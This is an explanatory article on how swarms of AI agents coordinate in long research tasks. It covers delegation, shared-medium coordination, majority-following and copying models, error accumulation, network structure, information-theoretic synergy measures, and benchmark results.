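# Emergent Coordination in Swarms of AI Agents: How Individual Decisions Produce Collective Outcomes in Long Research Tasks

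## What an agent swarm is and what counts as coordination

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work at the same time on one task or in one shared environment. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as running a program or opening a file, and sees the result, until it finishes or someone stops it. Companies and academic groups now leave swarms running for hours or days on engineering and research problems, from speeding up code for graphics processors to finding security flaws in open-source software. Some swarms have a leader and a plan. Others consist of identical agents that share a forum and have no leader, yet these agents sometimes divide the work, pick up each other's habits and take instructions from one another.

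Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define the loop formally in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent's history, *h*, initially contains only the task. The model maps this history to an action, *a* = π(*h*), and the environment returns an observation, *o* = E(*a*). The agent adds both to its history before choosing again. Two agents with the same model, tools and instructions therefore differ only in their histories, apart from randomness in text generation. So one agent can influence another's choices only by changing what enters the other's history. The histories of all the agents in a run, and the files and messages that passed between them, make up the run's trajectory.

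### Why use several agents

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a small research loop of this kind. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a single agent worked for two days on 630 lines of Python code that train a small language model. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that improved the training. Karpathy wanted the next version to resemble a research community more than a single doctoral student. Suppose that five agents take on the job and have two days to lower the model's loss, which is its prediction error, on text it did not see in training.

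A single agent is probably the sensible choice for a short job. Over two days, however, it reaches the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time, because every experiment adds code, logs and error messages to its history. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of an agent that does five independent subtasks in a row. By the fifth, its context still holds the text of the first four. Five agents with one subtask each hold only their own text, and they finish sooner because the experiments run in parallel. Giving a single agent more time may improve its results very little. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve on a machine-learning task scored out of 100.

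Working as a group has a drawback, which Kim and colleagues call the coordination tax. A lone agent has everything it has learned in one place, but a group has to condense what each member knows into notes or messages, and some of it gets lost. One of the five agents might try a larger batch size (the number of examples the model processes per training step), see the run crash and report that large batches fail, when the real cause was a memory setting it had changed at the same time. The other four might then avoid large batches for two days. Agents can also break each other's work by editing the same files. To prevent this, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave parallel workers separate copies of the code in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, which used almost the same loss-lowering task.

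### How one agent's decision reaches another

Delegation means that one agent hands a piece of work to another. A lead agent, or orchestrator, splits the task, starts subagents to do the parts, and combines their results. In the example, the lead agent might give one subagent the model's architecture and another the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), then re-plan when they report back. Wang and colleagues built a strict version to compare with their other teams. Workers waited for the orchestrator to assign them work, received no messages from each other, and dropped their current job when a new assignment came. Delegation suits today's models fairly well because a lead agent can use a subagent like any other tool, by sending it a prompt and getting back a result. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents have more trouble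 with peers, meaning long-lived agents with no clear hierarchy between them.

Peers usually rely on a shared medium, which is anything that several agents can write to and read from, such as a forum, a file store or a code repository. In the leaderless teams that Wang and colleagues studied, each agent worked on its own machine and could post titled notes to a forum, scan the titles and open the notes that looked useful. The forum did not send notes to agents automatically. If one of the five agents discovers on the first afternoon that a gentler start to the learning rate lowers the loss, it can post the change and the measured score, but another agent can benefit only after reading the post. Shen and colleagues used a simpler medium, a single document recording which changes had helped and which had crashed the training.

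A direct message, by contrast, appears in the recipient's history even if the recipient didn't look for it. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave agents on a grid a very limited form of this channel, short anonymous messages that only nearby agents received. In practice the channels overlap. A forum post that tells a named teammate what to run next is a note, a message and an act of delegation at once. Such posts are not unusual. Of the 707 forum runs that Wang and colleagues examined with one model, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate.

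Agents can also coordinate through a shared medium, without addressing one another. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, describes how a particular shape in the half-built nest triggers a building action, which changes the shape, and the new shape triggers the next action by the same termite or another. This resolved the old puzzle of how a colony's work can look organised when each insect seems to work alone. In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, Heylighen (2016) defines the mechanism more generally as work leaving a trace in the environment that stimulates further work. For language-model agents, the traces are ordinary by-products of their work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code commits,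 annotations on documents and entries in task queues as examples. An agent that saves a faster training script under an obvious file name may redirect the other four without messaging them.

### What counts as coordination

Reading another agent's trace is coordination only in a weak sense. Malone and Crowston (1994) defined coordination more strictly, as the management of dependencies between activities. Task dependency is the degree to which one agent's part of the work relies on or constrains another's. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) designed a task that consists almost entirely of such dependency. In one run, one agent received the number 861298 and another 659838. Each had to add up the digits of its own number and then report the product of the two sums. The sums are 34 and 39, so neither agent could calculate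 the product, 1,326, without the other's sum. Two more agents in the same run had self-contained arithmetic to do. One of them opened an entry that the other had stored, noted that the value was wrong and submitted its own answer. Information passed between agents in both pairs, but only the first pair had a dependency to manage.

Most research work lies between these cases. The best learning rate depends on the batch size, so if one agent tunes the learning rate while another tunes the batch size, each can report an improvement, but the two changes together may make the model worse. Shen and colleagues allowed for this by having a coordinator merge the changes into one program when more than one worker improved the loss in the same round. The merged version was kept only if it beat the best single change. Agents looking for bugs in separate programs depend on each other much less, since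 a bug that one agent misses does not invalidate what another finds.

Several agents working at once may merely be running in parallel. In best-of-N sampling, for example, five copies each try to reduce the loss without communicating, and someone keeps the best result at the end. Even agents running this way can look coordinated. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They ran on the same model in the same situation, which is enough to produce identical choices without the agents influencing one another.

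In led coordination, a designer or a designated lead agent fixes the roles or assignments. If the designer does this, no agent needs to be in charge. For example, Shen and colleagues tested a relay in which they set the roles and the order in advance. An architecture expert, an optimiser expert and an efficiency expert took turns editing the same program, going round twice before any training took place.

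Emergent coordination arises from the agents' own interaction without being specified in any agent's instructions. Ruan and colleagues define it as ordered behaviour at the level of the group that comes from local interaction without central control. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from asking how well agents perform within a given structure to asking what structure their interactions produce. For example, the five agents might start announcing each experiment before they run it, so that nobody repeats it, although their instructions mention no such rule. Wang and colleagues saw a similar habit in most of their teams on one task. The agents came up with the announcements themselves, but their prompt had advised them to check the forum before each new experiment because a teammate might already have tried the idea.

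### The scale from led to emergent

Such mixtures are normal, so it makes more sense to place a swarm on a scale than in one of two categories. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) calls the ends of the scale exogenous (structure imposed from outside) and endogenous (structure from within), and compares four main protocols along it.

| Protocol | What the designer fixes | What the agents choose | Model calls for N agents |
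|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent has authority over the rest | The coordinator assigns all roles and phases; the others carry them out in parallel | N + 1 |
| Sequential | The order of turns | Each agent sees the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | N |
| Broadcast | Two rounds | All agents announce intended roles at once, then decide in the light of the announcements | 2N |
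| Shared | Access to a record of roles from earlier tasks | All agents decide at once and independently | N |

Sequential is the clearest mixed case because the designer sets the order of turns but leaves the roles open. Shared is harder to classify. Dochkina classes it as fully autonomous, and no agent in it takes orders, but the agents cannot see what their peers are doing on the current task and end up duplicating roles, as agents that merely run in parallel do. Removing the leader gives agents freedom, but whether they then coordinate depends on what they can see of one another.

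A leader can also emerge. Wang and colleagues closely examined one such run, in which five agents without assigned roles tried to locate the source of a groundwater contamination. One agent found a promising region. Eight minutes later a different agent thanked it and divided up the next experiments. This second agent spent about five hours assigning steps by name and ruling out directions for everyone, and at one point it told a teammate to wait. The teammates complied, as can be seen in the submission logs. During those hours the team worked much as it would have under an appointed lead agent. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of the 707 runs, and this team finished fourth of the ten five-agent teams on that task.

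The meaning of "leader" also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues looked for agents that gave instructions. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of distributed coordination, defines an emergent leader as any agent that receives more than one and a half times the group's average number of messages. That criterion could also pick out an agent that is overloaded with messages but doesn't direct the others.

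### Two questions for the evidence

When a swarm appears to work well together, the coordination may come from the agents' interaction, from the designer's prompt, or from habits that all copies of a model share. Researchers therefore need to read the prompts in full. In an Anthropic experiment on building games, even the baseline prompt, which had no assigned roles or chief executive, included an instruction to form teams. Researchers also need to examine the trajectory, because the final program does not show who influenced whom. An active forum is not sufficient evidence of coordination, since a message can carry information about its sender without changing what the receiver does. A stronger test is to cut the communication channel and keep everything else the same. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by giving each agent a store that looked the same as before but that no other agent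 could see.

The other question is whether coordination produces a better result than the same effort spent separately. Wang and colleagues illustrate best-of-N sampling with five independent runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, where higher is better. The average is 5.4, but best-of-N sampling keeps the 9. A team of five agents that scores 7 therefore beats the average single agent but does worse than the best of five independent ones. A fair test gives each arrangement the same budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compute or time. Many published comparisons don't do this. Epoch AI cites a multi-agent research system from Anthropic that outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but the system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from coordination.

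Budgets that match on one measure can differ on another. Shen and colleagues compared their arrangements over equal numbers of research rounds, but a round with subagents could include up to four training jobs, compared with one for the single agent, so they also reported the number of proposals and the total training time. Wang and colleagues gave every agent the same number of hours, alone or in a team. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task, so a comparison at equal token use would have been somewhat more favorable to the independent agents.

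## Formal models of how individual choices add up

The simplest models of group behaviour predict what a group will do when every agent follows the same short rule. They leave out most of what happens in a research run, such as writing code or interpreting a failed experiment, but they are useful for judging swarms because they show how much apparent coordination can arise without any planning.

### Copying what others chose

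Suppose the five agents trying to lower a model's loss can start each experiment from either of two equally good training scripts, A and B. An agent with no reason to prefer one picks A with a probability equal to A's share of the past choices on record. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it resembles drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

Suppose the record starts with one use of each script. The first agent picks A with probability 1/2. If it does, the record holds two A's and one B, so the next agent picks A with probability 2/3. Another A raises the probability to 3/4. The chance that the first three agents all pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for a fair coin. Three B's are just as likely, so in half of all groups the first three agents would pick the same script. After *n* choices, every possible number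 of A's from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1), whereas the number of heads in *n* coin tosses would cluster around *n*/2.

The share of A settles down because each new choice counts for less. The first choice moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The expected share after the next choice always equals the current share, so the share has no tendency to return to the middle. Before anyone has chosen, all final shares between 0 and 100% are equally likely. If the first three agents happen to pick A, the chance that A ends up with the majority is already 15/16. Because the rule ignores quality, agents following it would be no more likely to settle on B if B were the better script.

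In the urn model, agents choose one after another, give old choices as much weight as new ones and never act on a preference of their own. If they could see only the latest hundred choices, one script would eventually drop out of view by chance, and no copier could bring it back. Habits, by contrast, keep both scripts in use. If each agent picks A out of habit 6% of the time, picks B out of habit 2% of the time and otherwise copies, the share of A drifts towards 6/(6 + 2) = 75%, whatever the first agents did. But the drift is so slow that, starting from the same even record, the expected share is only about 60% after a thousand choices.

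Some evidence suggests that people and AI agents behave roughly this way. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* that people who could see their neighbours' guesses and scores converged on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) report in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that proportional copying with a small allowance for habit also fits what AI agents wrote on a public wiki in June 2026.

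### Following the majority

An agent that copies in proportion picks A 60% of the time when 60% of the others have chosen it. Other agents might respond to the same majority more strongly or more weakly. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describe this with a model that physicists use for magnets. Each of *N* agents holds one of two opinions, which count as +1 and −1. The average opinion, *m*, is 0 for an even split and 0.2 for a split of 60 to 40. One at a time, a randomly chosen agent looks at everyone else's opinion and chooses again, picking +1 with probability

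P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The function tanh is S-shaped. It roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, agents choose either option with equal probability. At β = 3, if 60% of agents hold one option, an agent picks it about 77% of the time.

The average value of a new choice is P × (+1) + (1 − P) × (−1), or 2P − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*). The group stops drifting when new choices have the same average as the opinions they replace:

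*m* = tanh(β*m*).

An even split, *m* = 0, always satisfies this equation, but the group may not stay there. For small *m*, tanh(β*m*) is about β*m*. If β is 0.5, a lead of 0.10 produces new choices that average about 0.05, so the lead shrinks. If β is 2, the same lead makes them average about 0.20, and the lead grows until it levels off at 0.96, or about 98 agents against 2 in a group of 100. A lead therefore lasts only if β is above 1. Just above that threshold it is small, roughly √(3(β − 1)), so a β of 1.01 gives a split of about 59 to 41.

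Proportional copying is the boundary case because new choices average exactly *m*, so a lead tends neither to grow nor to shrink. This is why chance determines the size of the majority in the urn. When β is above 1, the size of the majority depends on β, and chance determines only which option wins.

Full agreement requires a stronger majority force. With β = 2, an agent that sees a unanimous group still dissents 1.8% of the time. A group of 20 therefore has 0.36 dissenters on average and will often be unanimous, while a group of 1,000 has at least 18 on average and will almost never be. The probability of dissent is about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters in a group of *N* agents falls below one only when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by a longer calculation. It is about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

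These models describe averages in large groups where every agent sees every other. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that simulations with language models converged to predictions of this kind above a critical population size. In a team of five, a single agent changing its mind moves *m* by 0.4, so chance can easily overturn a majority.

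### The experiment with up to 1,000 agents

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo and colleagues, Science Advances, 2026) tested whether language models behave like this, using ten Claude, GPT and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The opinions were two meaningless letters, and half of the agents started with each. At each step, one agent received a list of all the other agents' current opinions under random names, and the prompt asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt didn't mention agreement, and the agents had no memory between turns. Models tend to prefer some labels to others, especially "yes" to "no", so the researchers also swapped the labels at random to keep a preference shared by all copies of a model from looking like coordination.

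In groups of 50, the formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which to some extent went against small majorities. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, within ten choices per agent on average, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so full agreement became practically impossible above a critical group size. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The result for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain than those for smaller groups because the preprint's measurements of the time to agreement include only one run with 1,000 agents. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents split into factions whenever they failed to agree, and the factions stopped splitting once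 they were small enough.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) attributes the weaker majority force in larger groups to agents misreading longer lists. Itkin reasons that the threshold of β = 1 doesn't depend on group size, so a limit on group size can exist only if agents respond differently to longer lists. Itkin retested the idea on six models. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of supporters on each side, its β no longer fell as the group grew. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, counted perfectly and showed no limit.

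However, De Marzo and colleagues had found little difference in simple counting tasks as the lists got longer. Itkin also found that GPT-4o still identified the majority opinion in long lists when asked only which opinion was more common. So GPT-4o can probably find the majority in a long list, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own opinion.

The critical sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable. Itkin puts the limit for GPT-4o at about 900 agents, compared with 80 in the other study. Part of the gap probably comes from the definition, since Itkin's limit is the size at which β falls to 1 and even a lasting majority disappears. For example, β for DeepSeek's chat model stayed at about 1.9, so the model has no limit by Itkin's definition, but by the stricter threshold it would stop reaching full agreement at about 45 agents.

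Research differs from this experiment, which had no correct answer, no reward and no unequal information, as Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. When there is a correct answer, a strong majority force can do harm. If three of five agents wrongly believe that large batches crash the training, the other two may drop a promising line of work to join them. This is known as herding. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up preprints suggest models do conform to incorrect answers. The danger also depends on what agents can see of one another, which other experiments vary directly.

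### How errors accumulate

Mistakes can accumulate even if no agent copies another. Suppose a task has *n* parts, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, and the whole fails if any part does. If the failures are independent, all the parts succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, about eight times the failure rate of one agent doing one part. With 14 parts, failure is more likely than success. Kim and colleagues measured how much errors grow in working teams of agents, where the parts are rarely this separate.

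If a checker reviews each part, catches three quarters of the errors and has them corrected, each part fails with probability 0.0125 and the whole with probability 0.12. This assumes that corrections introduce no new errors and that the checker doesn't waste effort by rejecting sound work.

The formula also assumes that every part has to be right. That is reasonable for a training program that one bad edit can crash, but not for a search in which one success is enough. If five agents independently look for the same software bug and each has an even chance of missing it, all five miss it with probability 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Adding agents therefore makes the search less likely to fail, but makes the training program more likely to fail.

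Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent errors. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, most of the agents even gave their code branch the same name. Shared notes make errors more correlated, since one mistaken post can put the same error into several parts. If the ten parts tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails goes down, in the extreme case from 0.40 to 0.05. But the average is still half a faulty part per run, so in that extreme case all ten parts are wrong in one run out of twenty. In the bug search, correlation only makes the result worse, because if the five agents have identical blind spots, they miss the bug half the time, just as one agent would.

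A checker that shares the workers' misunderstandings is also less useful than it looks. Suppose 40% of the workers' errors come from a shared misunderstanding, so the checker misses them, and it catches three quarters of the rest. It then catches only 45% of all errors, and the whole fails with probability 0.24 instead of 0.12. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives bounds on how far a second approval can reduce errors, allowing explicitly for correlation between them. In practice, running the program may be a better check than asking another copy of the model, because a measurement isn't affected by the model's misunderstandings.

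### Sharing solutions without losing variety

Sharing can also hold a group back when everything it shares is correct. Suppose the quality of a training run depends on two settings, with the following scores (higher is better):

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 70 | 60 |
| High learning rate | 50 | 90 |

An agent with a low learning rate and a small batch scores 70. Changing either setting alone lowers the score, so an agent that changes one setting at a time stays at this local optimum and never finds the 90 that a high learning rate and a large batch would give. Suppose one of the five agents is at this point and the other four are at 50, with a high learning rate and a small batch. If the four immediately copy the settings that score 70, all five are stuck. If each of the four first changes one setting at random, each has an even chance of finding the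 90, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94. Sharing those settings then brings all five agents to 90.

Lazer and Friedman studied a much larger version of this problem in a 2007 simulation. Their agents copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own, and otherwise tried small changes to their own. As Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) summarise the result in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, a network in which agents saw only their immediate neighbours did better in the long run than one in which everyone saw everyone. Solutions spread slowly through the local network, so distant agents continue to explore other solutions in the meantime. In a ring of 100 agents, for example, a discovery needs 50 rounds to reach everybody.

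Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks*, which compared eight networks in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, and their members explored more than those in slower networks.

Barkoczi and Galesic obtained both results on the same task by changing only the copying rule. They simulated 100 agents that adjusted 15 settings over 200 rounds, and the effect of each setting depended on seven others. Agents looked at the solutions of three contacts, switched only if the one they considered beat their own, and otherwise experimented alone. Sparse networks did better when agents considered the highest-scoring of the three solutions, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, and dense networks did better when agents considered the most common one.

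When agents copied their best-scoring contact, the whole group quickly settled on a single solution. When they copied the most common solution among their contacts, several solutions stayed in use for longer and final scores were better in every network. Conformity helped here because agents compared scores before switching, which the agents choosing between meaningless letters couldn't do. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts already had. This fits the conformity rule, although nobody knows exactly what rule each person followed.

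The task may account for some of the difference. If no setting depends on another, there is only one peak, every rule eventually reaches it, and copying the best contact is fastest. A short deadline also favours fast copying, whose disadvantage appears only later. In the experiments by Mason and colleagues, networks made of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. Mason and Watts also used a different kind of problem from Lazer and Friedman, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on Mason and Watts's problem.

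Group performance also depends on whether agents can only copy a shared result or can build on it. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which group members can combine their perspectives to find solutions that none of them would reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently, and they did better in sparse networks than in dense ones. Dense networks were better when members mostly collaborated. In the paper's ten-round simulations, groups that collaborated for at least one round before they began copying had better best and average results when fully connected than when linked in a simple chain.

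If the five agents in the loss-lowering job sort the forum by measured loss and adopt the top script, they are copying the best contact, and keeping the forum closed for the first few hours might help them. If they instead combine each other's partial improvements into new scripts, the same delay would probably do more harm than good.

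## Measuring whether a group is more than its members

The models described so far start from a rule and predict what a group will do. Researchers studying a real swarm can record what the agents did, but they don't know what rule produced it, or whether the agents affected one another at all. Some therefore use information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

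### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Entropy measures how widely a team has spread its effort, and Anthropic has applied it to the ideas of a team of research agents. It is 0 bits when every agent pursues the same direction and 1 bit when the agents split evenly between two. Suppose nine agents pursue nine different directions. Each direction has 1/9 of the agents, so the entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If seven agents then gather on one direction and the other two each keep a direction of their own, the shares are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and the entropy falls to 0.99 bits, about the same as an even split between two directions. The entropy doesn't show why the agents moved. They may have been herding, or they may have found that the other directions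 were dead ends.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, X, reduces the uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose half of all training runs crash, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a run will crash, and suppose half the runs use large batches. If the large-batch runs are the ones that crash, knowing the batch size removes the whole bit. If large-batch runs crash three quarters of the time and small-batch runs a quarter of the time, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is the amount removed, which is 0.19 bits in this case and zero if crashes have nothing to do with batch size. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two things influenced the other, or whether something else influenced both.

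### Redundancy and synergy

Now suppose that a run crashes if exactly one of two settings has changed. One agent knows whether the batch size changed and another knows whether the memory setting changed. Each change happens half the time, independently of the other.

| Batch size changed | Memory setting changed | Run crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

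This pattern is called exclusive-or. If one agent knows only that the batch size changed and another knows only about the memory setting, each still faces an even chance of a crash. Each has 0 bits of information about the outcome, but together they have the full bit. Synergy is information that two sources provide only jointly. Redundancy is information that both sources have. If both agents could see the crash report, each would have 1 bit, and together they would still have 1 bit.

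Most real cases are mixtures. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

However, this gives three equations for four unknowns, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts separately, and different definitions give different answers. Suppose the run crashes only if both settings changed. Each agent then has 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and together they have 0.81. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with another definition, which counts as synergy only what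 someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing either agent's observation, and get 0.31 bits.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on an exclusive-or problem. Instances that saw only one of the two signals gave each answer a probability of 50%. An instance that saw both worked out the answer, and its forecasts captured 90% of the available bit. Multiplying the two separate forecasts together captured nothing, since the product of two even forecasts is also even. A swarm could lose synergy in the same way if its agents share only their conclusions. In the crash example, an agent would learn nothing from two forum posts that each put the risk at 50%, but could solve the problem if the posts stated which settings changed.

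### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are in the group.

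Riedl's plain-language page on the study (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. If the agents always make the same guess as each other, the total therefore keeps swinging above and below the target. To win, they have to guess differently, for example with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6. A single agent that chose the total itself would need at most nine guesses, by halving the range from 0 to 500 each time. Riedl chose the game to study whether agents complement each other, not to show that a group does better than one agent.

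Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range. The second prompt added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told the agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing and adapt their own guesses to complement the group. Because the third prompt gave agents the idea of complementing each other, only the division of roles, meaning who guesses high and who guesses low, could be emergent in that condition.

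To measure coordination, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and classed the result as high or low, because the games were too short for finer categories. The first measure is the synergy between pairs of agents over time. It is the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from both of their current guesses together. The second concerns the group's error, V, which is the total minus the target:

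I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent *k*'s guess now; V next).

A positive result suggests that the group is more predictable than its members' separate guesses can explain. A negative result is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. For example, if ten agents move in lockstep and each guess carries the same 0.3 bits about the next error as the current error does, the result is 0.3 − (10 × 0.3) = −2.7 bits. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive result can also mislead, because if the individual guesses predict almost nothing, the score reflects only how well the group's current error predicts its next one. A third measure is how well the guesses of three agents jointly predict the next error.

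Short records make unrelated things look related. Two coins tossed ten times each will usually show some mutual information by chance. Riedl therefore recalculated the measures on shuffled versions of each game. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which preserved the total but destroyed any stable roles. Another rearranged the rounds in short blocks to break up longer patterns over time. Riedl also simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, as a baseline without coordination.

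### What the prompts changed

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but the coordination measures did. Synergy between pairs was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and 18% when agents also thought about the others. The evidence from the group-error measure is weaker. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, although tests that combined all the groups were highly significant, a pattern that a few extreme groups can produce.

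On the measure for three agents, the agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than shuffled guesses did only in the third condition. Even there, all three agents' guesses together predicted it no better than those of the best two, and Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning themselves with the common feedback, which is a form of redundancy. Groups in this condition were also the most likely to have lasting differences between agents, with some consistently guessing higher than others. Thinking about the other agents therefore made groups steadier and more differentiated, but it didn't make them win significantly more often.

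Which conditions show synergy also depends on the statistical correction. When Riedl used three categories of guess instead of two and removed time trends, pair synergy was significant in the first two conditions but not in the third. When Riedl instead compared the groups with the mechanical agents, it was significant only in the third. Riedl considers the second correction stricter, which seems reasonable, but the result is not very secure because it reverses with the choice of correction.

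Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), and Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. This fits the idea that a group needs both a common direction and different contributions. Groups stop playing once they win, so losing groups have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished. The third prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy was about 3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0 to 7).

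Riedl repeated the game with four other models, which had the following success rates:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups with personas did better than plain ones for every model, but success fell in three of the four models when agents also had to think about the others. Differences between agents were not enough for a group to win. At least 80% of the Llama 8B groups had such differences in every condition, yet these groups nearly always lost. Qwen3 agents got stuck trying to reconcile halving the range with guessing what the others would do, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

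### SwarmBench

Riedl's agents couldn't see each other, but those in SwarmBench, a 2025 benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, each see a 5×5 patch of a grid, remember the last five rounds and can broadcast up to 120 characters to agents nearby. SwarmBench measures success at five tasks but does not calculate synergy. In Pursuit, agents surround a prey that moves faster than they do. In Synchronization, they repeatedly switch their lights on and off in unison. In Foraging, they carry food to a nest, and in Flocking, they arrange themselves into a given shape. In Transport, at least five agents must together push an obstacle out of an exit before they can escape.

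Ruan and colleagues ran thirteen models five times on each task, and no model was best at everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.6 points in Synchronization, compared with 4.0 for the runner-up, but it scored less than half as much as o4-mini in Pursuit. Eleven models scored zero in Transport. The other two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had standard deviations exactly twice their averages, which means that each scored in only one of its five runs.

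These scores are out of date, since all thirteen models are from 2025 or earlier. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that every agent follows using only local information, and tested it on SwarmBench and Silo-Bench with 16, 32 and 64 agents. With 64 agents on Silo-Bench, the policy succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for simple message exchange and fixed rules. More interaction alone did not close the gap. Zou and colleagues argue that proposals that make sense to each agent can be redundant, conflicting or out of date once many agents act on them. A different 2026 benchmark, also called *SwarmBench*, tests lead agents, so its scores are not comparable.

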